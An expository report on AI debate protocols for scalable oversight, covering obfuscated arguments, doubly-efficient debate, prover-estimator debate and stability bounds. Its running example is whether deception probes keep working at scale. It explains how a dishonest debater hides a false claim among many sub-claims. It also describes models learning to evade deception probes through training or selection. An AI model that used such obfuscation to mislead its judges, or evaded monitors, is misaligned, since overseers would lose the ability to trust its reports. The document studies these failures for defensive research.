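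In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said the team had not robustly shown by experiment that the strategy works. They had written a number of these arguments, looked them over and concluded that a debater could become good at making them with practice. They had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws, so there is no success rate to report.

### How to hide a false statement

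Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can build an argument whose flaw the debaters cannot find. She chooses a sub-claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that is probably true if her answer is right but has about an even chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies her answer, and defends each of these claims in the same way. After enough rounds, she is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

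A version in formal logic shows why the opponent cannot identify the flaw. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement A that neither debater can settle, and makes two claims: "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Her opponent, Bob, knows that one of the claims is false, but he can't tell which because he can't settle A.

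Alice can split each claim again with another statement that neither debater can settle. A true claim then splits into two true ones, and the false claim splits into one true and one false. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaf statements, and exactly one is false. As far as Bob can tell, each leaf has a 99.9% chance of being true. Whichever one he disputes, the judge will almost certainly find it correct, and Alice will win.

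The judge can't distrust arguments just for being long, because honest ones can be long too. Barnes and Christiano found that an honest argument for one of their physics answers had around 30 statements when less than half of it was worked out. Many of those statements, if wrong, could each have undermined the whole argument. A dishonest opponent could therefore say, "There is a mistake somewhere, but I can't find it," and sound like an honest opponent facing an obfuscated argument.

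A commenter on their report suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. But an expert's reasons for suspicion may be hard to convey. Someone who has solved hundreds of mechanics problems may feel that a certain approach makes a problem needlessly messy, but a judge without that experience cannot check the feeling.

### A composite number with no known factor

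Primality testing is an example where both debaters can be certain that a flaw exists. By Fermat's little theorem, 2ⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any odd prime n. For n = 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't show which numbers divide it. The Miller–Rabin test refines the same idea, and a computer can quickly apply it to numbers with hundreds of digits.

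Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which is about 9.5 here. She therefore asserts that 91 has no factor in any of the intervals 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9. Bob knows from a primality test that 91 is composite, which means at least one of these assertions is false. A few divisions show him that 7 is a factor, so he disputes the interval 6–7 and wins.

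Now let the number be RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two large primes. The test still shows Bob that it is composite. Alice divides the range up to its square root into 1,000 intervals and asserts that none of them contains a factor. She doesn't know the factors either. To choose the right interval every time, Bob would have to factor the number, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If he guesses, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right in the first round, and he must guess again each time Alice divides the chosen interval. After about 100 rounds, the dispute reaches a single number. The judge finds that it doesn't divide RSA-2048, so Alice wins even though her claim is false.

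Bob could instead present the primality test with a proof that it works. Alice can reply that the proof contains an error she cannot locate. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would defeat debate, because Bob might convince the judge that an error in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number. They were more worried about their physics arguments, where they saw no such obvious difference between the honest and dishonest sides.

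They concluded that debaters limited to polynomial time do not give the judge access to PSPACE. In the formal analogy, the judge can trust only conclusions in a smaller class, MA. For problems in MA, every correct "yes" answer has a supporting argument of polynomial length that a polynomial-time judge can check with a small chance of error, so the honest debater must be able to write the whole argument down.

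### Writing out every step

The 2023 doubly-efficient debate protocol works within this limit but reduces the human work. In the simplest version, people's answers are fixed, and everyone knows the procedure that is supposed to answer the question. The protocol has three moves.

1. Alice writes out every step of the procedure, including the answer she thinks a person would give wherever it calls for human judgement.
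2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier entries it depends on, and asks a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is correct.

Suppose three tests of the probes give detection rates of 95%, 93% and 91%, and the procedure averages them. The correct sum is 279 and the average is 93. Alice wants to report an average of 95, so she writes that the sum is 285 and that 285 divided by 3 is 95. Bob does the calculation himself and gets different numbers for both steps, but Alice's division is correct given the sum she wrote. He must therefore point to the first difference, the false sum, and the judge only has to add three numbers to check it.

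This reasoning works for a procedure of any length. If Alice's answer is false, her record must differ from the correct one somewhere, and the first difference can't follow from the correct entries before it. If her record is correct, any step Bob chooses will pass.

T is the number of steps in the procedure, and l is the length of a question to a person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove these bounds, which omit constant factors.

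| Party | Work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Honest Alice | Carries out the procedure once and records it | T log T |
| Honest Bob | Carries out the procedure once and compares the records | T log T |
| Dishonest debater | Anything at all | Unlimited |
| Judge | Checks one step, with at most one question to a person | l log T |

When T is a million steps, T log T is about 20 million. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest opponent, because a false step fails whenever the judge checks it, however much the opponent plans. The honest side therefore no longer needs the enormous computing power of Theorem 1.

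The protocol also blocks Alice's trick with RSA-2048. Her assertion that an interval contains no factor is not a step that a person can check, so she would have to write out the supporting divisions, and there are far too many for her to finish.

Honest Alice must predict human judgement extremely well. If she is right about 99.9% of the 100,000 questions in a record, about 100 of her entries will still be wrong, and Bob needs only one to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may assume AI systems are more accurate than they are, and they leave open whether approximate predictions could be enough.

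### When people's answers vary

The version for random answers, in which Alice states probabilities and the debaters jointly generate the random outcomes, tolerates some of these errors. But Alice could lie about thousands of probabilities, shifting each in her favour by too little for the judge to notice, and together these shifts could change the verdict.

The theorem's requirement that such errors grow at most K-fold, called the K-Lipschitz condition, limits this effect. Let M be the procedure, O the oracle that represents people's actual answers, and O′ any other oracle. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x,

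|P[Mᴼ(x) = 1] − P[Mᴼ′(x) = 1]| < K · max |P[O(z) = 1] − P[O′(z) = 1]|,

where the maximum covers all questions z. The left side is the change in the probability that the procedure returns yes, and the right side is K times the largest change for any single question.

K depends on how the procedure combines the answers. Suppose it asks 100 separate questions, people say yes to each 99.9% of the time, and it accepts only if every answer is yes. It then accepts about 90% of the time. If each probability falls by one percentage point, to 98.9%, it accepts only about 33% of the time. The ratio of the change in the acceptance probability to the change in each answer's probability is even larger for smaller changes, so K has to be about 95. If the procedure instead accepts whenever more than half of the answers are yes, and each has a 90% chance of being yes, K is only about 2.

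The number of human judgements grows with K², so the procedure that needs 100 yeses requires more than 2,000 times as many judgements as the majority vote. In a procedure of T steps, K can be as large as order T, but the protocol saves human effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of T.

Randomness also weakens the guarantee. The honest side always wins when answers are fixed, but when they are random, the theorem guarantees only that the judge's verdict will be correct at least 60% of the time. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would raise this to about 98%.

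### The cost of a complete argument

Prover-estimator debate requires a complete argument that people could check, given enough time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much work this takes with an AI system that writes software. The programmer must document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. In the older kind of debate, the programmer would explain only the one function that the reviewer questioned.

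There is a theoretical reason to expect that a checkable argument exists for whatever an AI system can work out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that human judgement and the system's reasoning are both computations, so on a widely held view in computer science, one can imitate the other with only a polynomial increase in the number of steps. But that increase may be far too large. For example, if the number of steps is squared, a million steps for the AI system become a trillion for people. The human version might even be as long as all the system's training text, because the system has learned shortcuts from that text and people would need to see the evidence for them.

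Expanding only the disputed part brings obfuscated arguments back. Alice would write a million steps in the AI system's own terms, Bob would choose one, and she would expand it into a million steps that people can check, for a total of two million steps instead of a trillion. But she can fill her short version with answers that neither debater knows, as she did with the intervals, and Bob again has to guess which one to dispute.

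The 2024 post explores a way for Bob to expose this bluff. He secretly multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the result. If she claims to know and gets it wrong, he can prove it, since he chose the factors. If she admits that she doesn't know, that counts against her only if the judge has reason to think the two problems are equally hard. Bob also can't prepare every kind of problem this way. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, even making up a puzzle together with its solution is hard.

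For a research claim, Bob would need a second agenda that looks just like a new one but whose outcome he knows and Alice doesn't. Past agendas have known outcomes, but a well-read Alice would recognise them. In the later prover-estimator protocol, Bob instead states how probable each sub-claim is, so he no longer needs to find the false one.

### Could anyone write out the case for the probes?

Part of the case would be straightforward. Alice could plan to collect every published test of deception probes, exclude the badly designed ones, fit a trend to the detection rates and extend it to 100 times the compute. Analysing 200 tests at 500 steps each would produce a record of 100,000 steps. One AI system could write this record, another could redo it, and people would have to decide only the disputed step. A funder would get a useful review of the evidence, in which a capable opponent had tried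 to find faults.

But one of those 100,000 steps is the judgement that the trend will continue, and the other steps do not make that judgement any easier. To replace it with steps that people can check, Alice would need to explain how training produces deceptive behaviour and why the probes would still detect it in a much larger model. Nobody has a theory detailed enough to write out those steps.

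An experienced researcher may still have good reason to be confident in the probes. Barnes and Christiano think that experts are justified in being 90% confident much more often than they can write an argument establishing this for a layperson. The 2023 protocol lets Alice write the argument herself, but the theorem then concerns whether a valid argument of limited length exists. If the probes would work but nobody can write such an argument, Alice loses. Her loss would show that the argument is missing, and the funder should not take it as evidence that the probes will fail.

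If the funder accepts a shorter argument instead, it may contain a flaw that is hard to find. Suppose Alice's argument rests on 1,000 statements about existing models, one for each combination of ten kinds of deception, ten models and ten stages of training. Each statement is that the probes can still read the relevant feature in that situation, and the argument fails if any statement is false. Both debaters have the models, but checking one statement takes a week of computing. Both suspect that at least one statement is false, because they have seen many monitoring methods fail in some unexpected situation.

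Suppose exactly one of the 1,000 statements is false and Bob can check only 50. He has a 5% chance of finding it. If he doesn't, he can only say that each statement is very likely true but that he doubts that all of them are. This can be reasonable, because if each statement has an independent 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all 1,000 are true is only about 37%. But Bob could say the same if every statement were true, and in both cases the judge would see a long list in which every checked statement was correct.

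### Flaws that more computation would not reveal

With enough computing time, Bob could check all 1,000 statements. In many ordinary cases of obfuscation, such as a search for the best solution to a problem, he can win if he gets more resources. A reply under the 2024 post therefore suggests a test in which developers give one side more resources and see whether the answer changes.

The test works only if the flaw is already present in something the debaters can examine. The case for the probes could fail in several ways, and what it would take to discover the failure depends on which one it is.

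| Possible flaw | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| An arithmetic error in one of the 200 analyses | Repeating the analyses |
| A feature that the probes cannot read in an existing model | Running up to 1,000 week-long checks |
| Failure in a larger model with a fully specified recipe | Training that model |
| A future training method that teaches models to hide deception | Seeing what developers invent and use |

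Enough computation could settle whether the first two flaws exist. It could also settle the third, but the computation is the experiment that the funder hoped to avoid. Bob could not settle the fourth even by examining every existing model and repeating every calculation, because the answer depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. Doubly-efficient debate reduces the computing power that an honest debater needs, and work on obfuscated arguments deals with flaws that take too much computation to locate, but neither supplies missing evidence.

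Barnes and colleagues excluded a related difficulty from their experiments. They had tried a question about the surprising behaviour of slinkies, the toy springs. Videos clearly showed the right answer, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation. They dropped the question because they did not expect debate to work when a debater could say only what the evidence shows, not why. This was sensible for studying arguments about physics, but it means their results provide little evidence about questions whose answers can be observed but not yet explained, which are common in research on AI models.

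A researcher's intuition falls somewhere between the two kinds of flaw. Barnes told Filan that a model may trust a rule of thumb only because it worked throughout training. The model could in principle defend the rule by stating how well it did on each half of the training data, and the opponent could dispute one half, but the model will not have kept those records. A researcher who has watched dozens of promising methods fail may likewise recognise the signs of failure in a new one without remembering the details of each case. The evidence once existed, and someone could perhaps reconstruct it with great effort, but neither debater can produce it for the judge.

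When the evidence does not exist, Bob can still say that the probes may fail for a reason nobody can identify yet. This is true, but equally true of every other agenda the funder might consider. If the judge counts it as a refutation, no agenda can win, and if she ignores it, Alice can win with any case that has no visible flaw.

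## How much may hang on one sub-claim

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 and revised it in July 2026. If Bob suspects a flaw but cannot locate it, the protocol lets him express his suspicion as a probability. The tradeoff is that an honest Alice can count on winning only if a few mistaken sub-claims would not easily overturn her conclusion.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

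Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. A debate in which they split claims d times goes as follows.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. The protocol draws a yes or a no at random with that probability, and Alice gets a small starting reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into sub-claims.
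3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of answers to the sub-claims. This also fixes his probability for each sub-claim taken alone.
4. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's probabilities, and the aggregator turns it into a verdict on the claim. If Bob is consistent, the verdict will be yes as often as he said before the split. If he is not, Alice gains on average in proportion to the gap, provided that she named the right direction. If she named the wrong one, she loses as much.
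5. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and the debate continues on that.
6. After the last split, a person decides the remaining statement. Alice gains or loses the difference between that answer, counted as 1 or 0, and Bob's probability.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice now chooses where the debate goes, so she has to know where Bob is wrong, and she can't learn this from an obfuscated argument. Suppose she defends a false claim with 1,000 statements that must all be true for the claim to hold, and both debaters know that exactly one is false but not which. Bob gives the claim a probability of 0% and each statement 99.9%, and he considers only combinations in which exactly one statement is false. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the check in step 4. She can still pick a statement and say that 99.9% is too low. If the statement is true, she gains 0.001, and if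 it is false, she loses 0.999. Her average gain is 0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999, which is zero.

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare this to reviewing software in which one giant function contains all the logic for a task. The reviewer can be fairly sure that the code is full of bugs without finding any, and whoever wrote it probably can't find them either.

But now suppose that all 1,000 statements are true. Bob can state the same probabilities, even though he is completely wrong about the claim. Alice knows that every statement is true and says that 99.9% is too low. She gains only 0.001, so her honest argument scores almost as little as the dishonest one.

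Barnes, whose team first described obfuscated arguments, made a similar point in a comment on the post. She was impressed by the formal work but did not think it solved her original examples. She thought the difficulty had always been telling large honest arguments from obfuscated ones, because anyone could avoid false conclusions by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

### Why the rewards grow

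Bob's best way to mislead is to spread a large error about the claim thinly over the sub-claims. The protocol counters this by increasing the reward each round.

In this example, Alice splits a true claim once, into three true sub-claims, at least two of which must hold for the claim to hold. The rewards grow by a factor of 1.5, so the starting reward is at most 0.44, the consistency check has a weight of 0.67 and the final answer a weight of 1. Alice always says that Bob's probabilities are too low. Her average rewards are as follows.

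| Bob's probability for the claim | For each sub-claim | Starting reward | Consistency check | Final answer | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 100% | 0.13 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 53% | 0.13 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.13 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

When Bob puts each sub-claim at 53%, he implies a 70% chance that two of the three, picked at random, are false. Each sub-claim belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so it is false with probability 70% × 2/3, or about 47%. This turns Bob's 70-point error into errors of 47 points, and he can't make them smaller without contradicting himself. His error has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, but Alice's reward for exposing it has grown by the same factor, so he does best by telling the truth at the start.

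The factor of 1.5 applies only to this split. If all three sub-claims had to hold, Bob could blame just one each time, and his errors would shrink by a factor of three.

### Stability and the error in its first definition

Stability limits this shrinking. In the revised version, a decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the verdict is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever Bob's probability for each sub-claim is within ε of the truth. The example with three sub-claims has ρ = 1.5. When ρ is low, Bob cannot be badly wrong about the claim if he is nearly right about every sub-claim.

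The revised version reports that the main theorem of the 2025 preprint had an error in its definition of stability. The preprint called a decomposition stable if the error in the verdict was smaller than ε whenever Bob's probability for each sub-claim, given the outcomes of the earlier ones, was within ε of the truth. This meant that errors had to shrink from the sub-claims to the claim.

This definition leaves out errors that occur together. Suppose twelve sub-claims support a claim, at least six must be true, and ten are. To overturn the claim, five of the ten have to fail. If each has at most a 10% chance of failing whatever happened to the others, the chance that five fail is about 0.16%, so the argument looks very safe. But Bob can say that a random five have a 20% chance of failing together. Each sub-claim then has only a 10% chance of failing, but the claim has a 20% chance. Under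 Bob's numbers, a further failure is very likely once four sub-claims have failed, so the old limit on conditional probabilities does not apply. Alice can challenge only one sub-claim, and she will usually find that Bob's probability for it is off by just 10 points.

In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving described a stable argument as one in which 90% belief in each sub-claim should produce, say, 95% belief in the claim. No argument can meet that description under the corrected definition, because the sub-claims might all fail together, and then the claim would fail too. So ρ is at least 1 whenever the verdict depends on the sub-claims at all. Errors can stay the same size or grow, and the rewards have to grow by a factor of ρ in each round to compensate.

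### What the two theorems guarantee

The completeness result assumes that Alice knows the right answer to every sub-claim and has a ρ-stable decomposition. If she is honest, her expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. With ρ = 1.5 and one split, this bound is 1/1.5² ≈ 0.44, as shown in the first row of the table.

The soundness result covers every way of playing that Alice might adopt, including obfuscation and unstable arguments. For each one there is a Bob who holds her average reward to

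(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η can be as small as desired if Bob uses more computation. An Alice who is right 70% of the time therefore earns at most about 70% of what a fully honest Alice can secure. Since this does not depend on stability, the protocol still penalises false answers when nobody has a stable argument. What it loses is the ability to reward true ones.

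Bob's computation grows as 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims in a split, because he has to assign a probability to every combination of answers. For twelve sub-claims, this factor is about 69 billion. The computation also grows with 1/η², and η has to be small compared with Alice's honest reward. After three splits, this requirement multiplies the computation by 256 if ρ is 2 and by about 430 million if ρ is 12.

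The proof that a suitable Bob exists starts with arbitrary probabilities and corrects them whenever Alice could distinguish them from the truth. The number of corrections is limited, so the final Bob is of limited size. But each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that no one can run the procedure. Training would have to find such a Bob by other means.

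Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this with small language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models debated reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and stronger commercial models decided the leaf statements. Over roughly 100 training iterations, the estimator's probabilities did not become reliably more accurate, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. In one transcript, the estimator stayed near 50% at every level, while the prover's sub-claims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support.

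Guan and Hou do not think this refutes the protocol. Their debates were shallow, and they never tested obfuscation directly. They also trained the estimator to match the stronger models' answers, whereas in the protocol it learns from the game's rewards. Because the models were so weak, the failure is poor evidence about what capable debaters would learn, but it does show that well-designed rewards are not enough to produce capable debaters.

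### Drawing the sub-claim at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that gives Bob a simpler task. Alice splits the claim and commits to a yes or no on every sub-claim. Combining these answers with the agreed aggregator must give her answer to the original claim. Bob then measures the fragility of her argument. If the fragility exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob draws one sub-claim at random and the debate continues on that. After the last split, a person decides the remaining statement, and Alice wins if her answer matches that decision.

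The measure is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of how many questions a verifier must ask to check a proof. Call a set of sub-claims sensitive if changing Alice's answers to all of them would change the verdict. The fractional block sensitivity is the solution to a linear program, a problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a sum when other sums have fixed limits. In this case each sensitive set B gets a weight w_B of zero or more, and the aim is to

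maximise Σ w_B, where for each sub-claim the weights of the sets containing it add up to at most 1.

Every linear program has a companion, called its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual gives each sub-claim i a weight t_i of zero or more, and the aim is to

minimise Σ t_i, where in each sensitive set the weights of its sub-claims add up to at least 1.

Bob solves the dual and draws sub-claim i with probability t_i divided by the total.

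For example, suppose the deception probes will keep working if training does not teach models to evade them and at least two of three planned tests succeed. Alice says yes to all four sub-claims. The sub-claim about evasion is sensitive alone, and so is any pair of tests. Bob therefore gives evasion a weight of 1 and each test a weight of 1/2, for a total of 2.5, so he draws evasion 40% of the time and each test 20% of the time. He has a 40% chance of drawing a sub-claim Alice got wrong, whether she is wrong about evasion or about two of the tests.

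Bob doesn't need to know which sub-claim is false. If Alice is wrong about the claim, correcting all her mistakes on the sub-claims would change the aggregator's verdict to the correct one. The mistaken sub-claims therefore form a sensitive set, with a total weight of at least 1. All the weights sum to at most ρ, so Bob's chance of drawing a mistaken sub-claim is at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies to the sub-claim he draws, so after d splits, the probability that he has reached a statement Alice is wrong about is at least 1/ρᵈ, however she plays.

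Fractional block sensitivity is the same quantity as ρ in the revised definition of stability. When Bob the estimator spreads an error of ε over the sub-claims, he chooses the probability that each sensitive set is wrong, with the constraint that no sub-claim is wrong with probability above ε. This is the first linear program multiplied by ε. The two protocols therefore suit the same arguments, but their guarantees differ.

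| | Prover-estimator debate | Debate by weighted draw |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the next sub-claim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| What Bob needs | Probabilities that Alice cannot tell from the truth | The aggregator and Alice's answers |
| Protection against false answers | On average over many questions | On every question |
| Equilibrium | Alice commits to a way of playing and Bob adapts to it | Each side has a best way of playing, whatever the other does |
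| An honest argument that is too fragile | Earns Alice very little | Loses at once |

The difference between average-case and worst-case guarantees matters to a funder with a single decision to make. Suppose Alice can answer the sub-claims on all but 1% of the training questions, and her decompositions are stable on all but 1%. According to the revised proof, she answers fewer than 5% of the questions wrongly at equilibrium. She could still answer almost 500 out of 10,000 questions wrongly, including every question about whether a research agenda will scale. The guarantee of Li and colleagues, by contrast, holds for each question separately.

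Prover-estimator debate has a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player moves first and the other responds. A Bob who defeats one Alice may not defeat another, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. That way she always trains against an opponent who has adapted to her. Irving added in a reply under the post that Bob must also have access to what Alice knows, because a much stronger Alice may find arguments that he cannot defend against. In the newer protocol, Bob follows one fixed rule against every opponent, and the rule works even if Alice knows far more than he does.

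### Two ways to combine twelve sub-claims

The following example applies these formulas to invented numbers and does not come from any of the papers. Suppose Alice says that m sub-claims are true, and the claim holds if at least k are. To overturn it, m − k + 1 of the m must be false. Bob can give each of them a weight of 1/(m − k + 1), which puts the sensitivity at

m / (m − k + 1).

If Alice says that ten of twelve sub-claims are true and six are enough, the sensitivity is 10/5, or 2. If all twelve must be true, it is 12/1, or 12. The formula also fits the majority vote among 99 published papers that Li and colleagues discuss. If Alice says that 66 papers support her claim, the sensitivity is 66/17, or about 4. If she says that only 50 do, it is 50, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find the one that changes the result.

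Now let the debaters split three times, in the same way each time, and let a person who decides a leaf statement be wrong 5% of the time, independently in each run. An honest Alice always arrives at a leaf about which she is right, so she loses 5% of her runs. If a dishonest Alice has a sensitivity of 2, Bob reaches a false leaf in at least 1/8 of the runs. She loses 95% of these and 5% of the rest:

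1/8 × 95% + 7/8 × 5% = 16.25%.

| | Six of twelve are enough, and Alice claims ten | All twelve must hold |
|---|---|---|
| False sub-claims needed to overturn the claim | 5 | 1 |
| Sensitivity | 2 | 12 |
| Runs that reach a false leaf | at least 1 in 8 | at least 1 in 1,728 |
| Runs an honest Alice loses | 5% | 5% |
| Runs a dishonest Alice loses | at least 16.25% | at least 5.05% |
| Runs needed to tell them apart with 95% confidence | about 75 | about 1.9 million |

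The tree has 12³, or 1,728, leaves. When all twelve sub-claims must hold, asking people about every leaf several times would take far less work than running 1.9 million debates. A deeper tree has too many leaves to check this way. After ten splits it has about 62 billion, while Bob still reaches a false leaf in at least 1 of 1,024 runs when the sensitivity is 2.

A high limit ρ admits more fragile arguments, but the developers have to run many more debates to check them. With a limit of 2, Alice would lose at once if she said that all twelve sub-claims hold, even if they do.

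### When the judge repeats the same mistake

The calculation above assumes that the judge's errors are independent from one run to the next. In 1.9 million runs, each of the 1,728 leaves would come up about 1,100 times, and a judge who gets a leaf wrong the first time will probably get it wrong again, in which case more runs would repeat the mistake instead of averaging it out.

In the argument where six of twelve sub-claims are enough, all of Alice's false sub-claims might reduce to statements that present trends will continue. If people wrongly accept any such statement, Bob still reaches a false leaf in at least one run out of eight, but the judge accepts it. Alice then loses only through the remaining random errors, in about 5% of runs. An honest debater loses at the same rate, so no number of further runs would distinguish the two. In 10,000 runs Alice would lose about 500 times, compared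 with at least 1,625 times without the shared mistake.

Another kind of dependence, easily confused with this one, helps Bob. If all ten sub-claims that Alice calls true rest on the trend continuing, and it does not continue, then all ten are false and Bob draws a false one every time. The shared assumption is a problem only if the judge believes it too.

A commenter on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving asked what would happen if judges always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. Alice writes the sub-claims, so she can choose their tone. Bob could try to predict the biased ratings, but these may contradict each other. Alice could then catch him either disagreeing with the judge or contradicting himself. Irving replied that debate is a faster way to carry out a long procedure built from human judgements, and that bias can spoil this procedure even before debate speeds it up. He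 was particularly worried about automated safety research, because "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work".

### What no protocol can avoid with a black-box judge

Li and colleagues prove that, if human judgement is a black box, no protocol can handle fragile arguments with as few human judgements as robust ones need. Their proof treats Bob and the judge as one checker and makes assumptions that favour it. Bob is honest, the whole tree is visible from the start, and the checker can choose each question based on earlier answers and talk to Alice as much as it likes. It can ask the human-judgement oracle at most m questions.

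In the example where all twelve sub-claims must hold at each level, suppose that people in one world say yes to all 1,728 leaves. In a second world, they say no to a single leaf, which makes the claim false. The checker can't distinguish the two worlds until it asks about that leaf, which can be one it is unlikely to choose. With 100 questions, its chance of finding the leaf is at most 100 in 1,728, or about 6%. In general, with m questions and d levels, the chance is at most m/ρᵈ when every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. To be right 90% of the time in both worlds, the checker must ask at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions. With three levels, this comes to 7 questions if the sensitivity is 2 and 1,383 if it is 12.

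Li and colleagues call their protocol instance-optimal because the work it requires grows at the same rate as this lower bound on each question, not only in the worst case. The bound assumes that the leaves are all different questions, because if every leaf were the same question, one answer would settle the claim.

The black-box assumption seems most open to doubt. The debaters have learned a great deal about how people judge things, and a good critic often has a hunch about where an argument is weak. Suppose Bob's hunch is right half of the time at each of three splits. He then reaches a false leaf in 1 run out of 8, even if all twelve sub-claims must hold, compared with 1 in 1,728 if he picks at random. Hunches like these can't support a guarantee, though, because a dishonest Alice would look for arguments where Bob has no hunch.

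Barnes hopes for a protocol that can tell the two situations apart and accept a large, fragile argument only if the debaters could quickly locate any flaw in it. Li and colleagues also leave room for progress beyond the black box, but they doubt that anyone could adapt the methods behind IP = PSPACE to human judges.

### Drug trials and research agendas

Neither protocol is much use unless people can find stable arguments for the claims they care about. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that they can in empirical science, and give studies of a drug as an example. Suppose Alice says that 16 of 20 trials found a benefit, and the agreed standard is at least 11. She would have to misreport at least six of those 16 trials to mislead anyone about the conclusion, so the sensitivity is 16/6, or about 2.7.

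Scientists who combine studies already run a similar test by leaving out one study at a time and seeing whether the conclusion changes. This is a weaker test than sensitivity. If 12 of the 20 trials found a benefit, leaving out any one trial would not change the conclusion, but two misreported trials would overturn it, and the sensitivity is 6.

As with the drug trials, the claim that the probes detect deception in today's models depends on many test results, and a few mistakes among them would not matter much. But whether an agenda will succeed often depends on several premises that must all hold. One example is the plan for using debate set out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). Its summary lists four ingredients that would together ensure that training rewards the right behaviour: debate, guarantees that training explores enough possible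 behaviours, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. A fifth, continued training while the system is in use, would then make the system behave well enough for uses where single mistakes do little harm.

This argument that the plan will work has a sensitivity of 5. That is manageable for a single split, because people can examine five premises one by one. But if each premise depends on five others, and each of those on five more, Bob may reach a false leaf in only 1 run out of 125.

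More evidence for each premise doesn't solve the problem. If each of the five premises rests on eleven pieces of evidence, of which six must be sound, the argument's sensitivity rises to 55/6, or about 9, because Bob may now draw a sound piece of evidence even for a false premise. In the 2025 version of the theory, Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that a stable version of an argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports each statement people must judge, because majority votes would reduce errors. But under the corrected definition, Bob may claim that the errors occur together, and majority votes can't make up for the number of premises.

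Even in 2025, they left open whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent. For some research questions, independent evidence is hard to imagine. Jacob Pfau, a researcher who joined the discussion of their post, gave the example of which experiment to run next. He proposed studying a simpler stand-in, in which debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and only the debaters can see the proof. They would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that would look like.

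The limit on sensitivity also favours sceptics of an agenda over its supporters. If Alice claims that all five premises hold, her claim has a sensitivity of 5. If she claims that the plan will fail because human input will be poor, the sensitivity is 1, since her conclusion can be wrong only if she is mistaken about that premise. With a limit of 2, a supporter loses even if every premise is true, while a sceptic who is right can win.

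The effect is reversed for a claim that needs only one of several things to be true. "At least one of these five monitoring methods will still work in much larger models" has a sensitivity of 1, however many of the five Alice says will work. Its denial, that none of them will, has a sensitivity of 5. A funder who supports several methods at once may need only the weaker claim that at least one will work.

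Alice might try to make a fragile argument pass by changing the aggregator so that the plan counts as sound if at least three of its five premises hold. This would lower the sensitivity to 5/3, which is within the limit. But the plan is unsound if human input is poor, even if the other four premises hold, so the new aggregator could give a wrong verdict on the plan from correct answers about the premises. Anyone checking the aggregator before the debate should reject it.

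## When a debate may stop

All of these protocols, like the debate in Theorem 1, have a last move, after which the verdict is final. Arguments about research have no natural end, because someone can almost always raise another consideration, and it may overturn a conclusion that everyone had good reason to accept.

### Arguments that a new fact can defeat

Such arguments are called defeasible. They give a good reason for their conclusion, but a new fact can cancel that reason even if all the original premises are true. In a deduction, true premises guarantee the conclusion and adding premises cannot remove the guarantee, so nothing else the judge learns will make 9 a prime number.

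In the following invented exchange about the deception probes, every statement is true, and the judge starts out doubtful.

| Step | New consideration | Will the probes still work? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, from Alice | The probes caught at least 90% of deceptive answers in five models of increasing size. | Probably yes |
| 2, from Bob | Nobody trained those five models against the probes. Some developers now penalise models that set off the probes, which teaches models to evade them. | Probably no |
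| 3, from Alice | The developers of the largest models have ruled this out and use the probes only to test finished models. | Probably yes |
| 4, from Bob | Those developers train many versions of each model and release one that sets off few alarms, which favours versions that evade the probes. | Probably no |

Alice wins if the debate stops after three statements, but Bob wins if it stops after four. Alice might add a fifth, such as that the developers compare only three or four versions, too few to favour evasion much. The debaters cannot settle the dispute by narrowing it to a false leaf, because no leaf is false.

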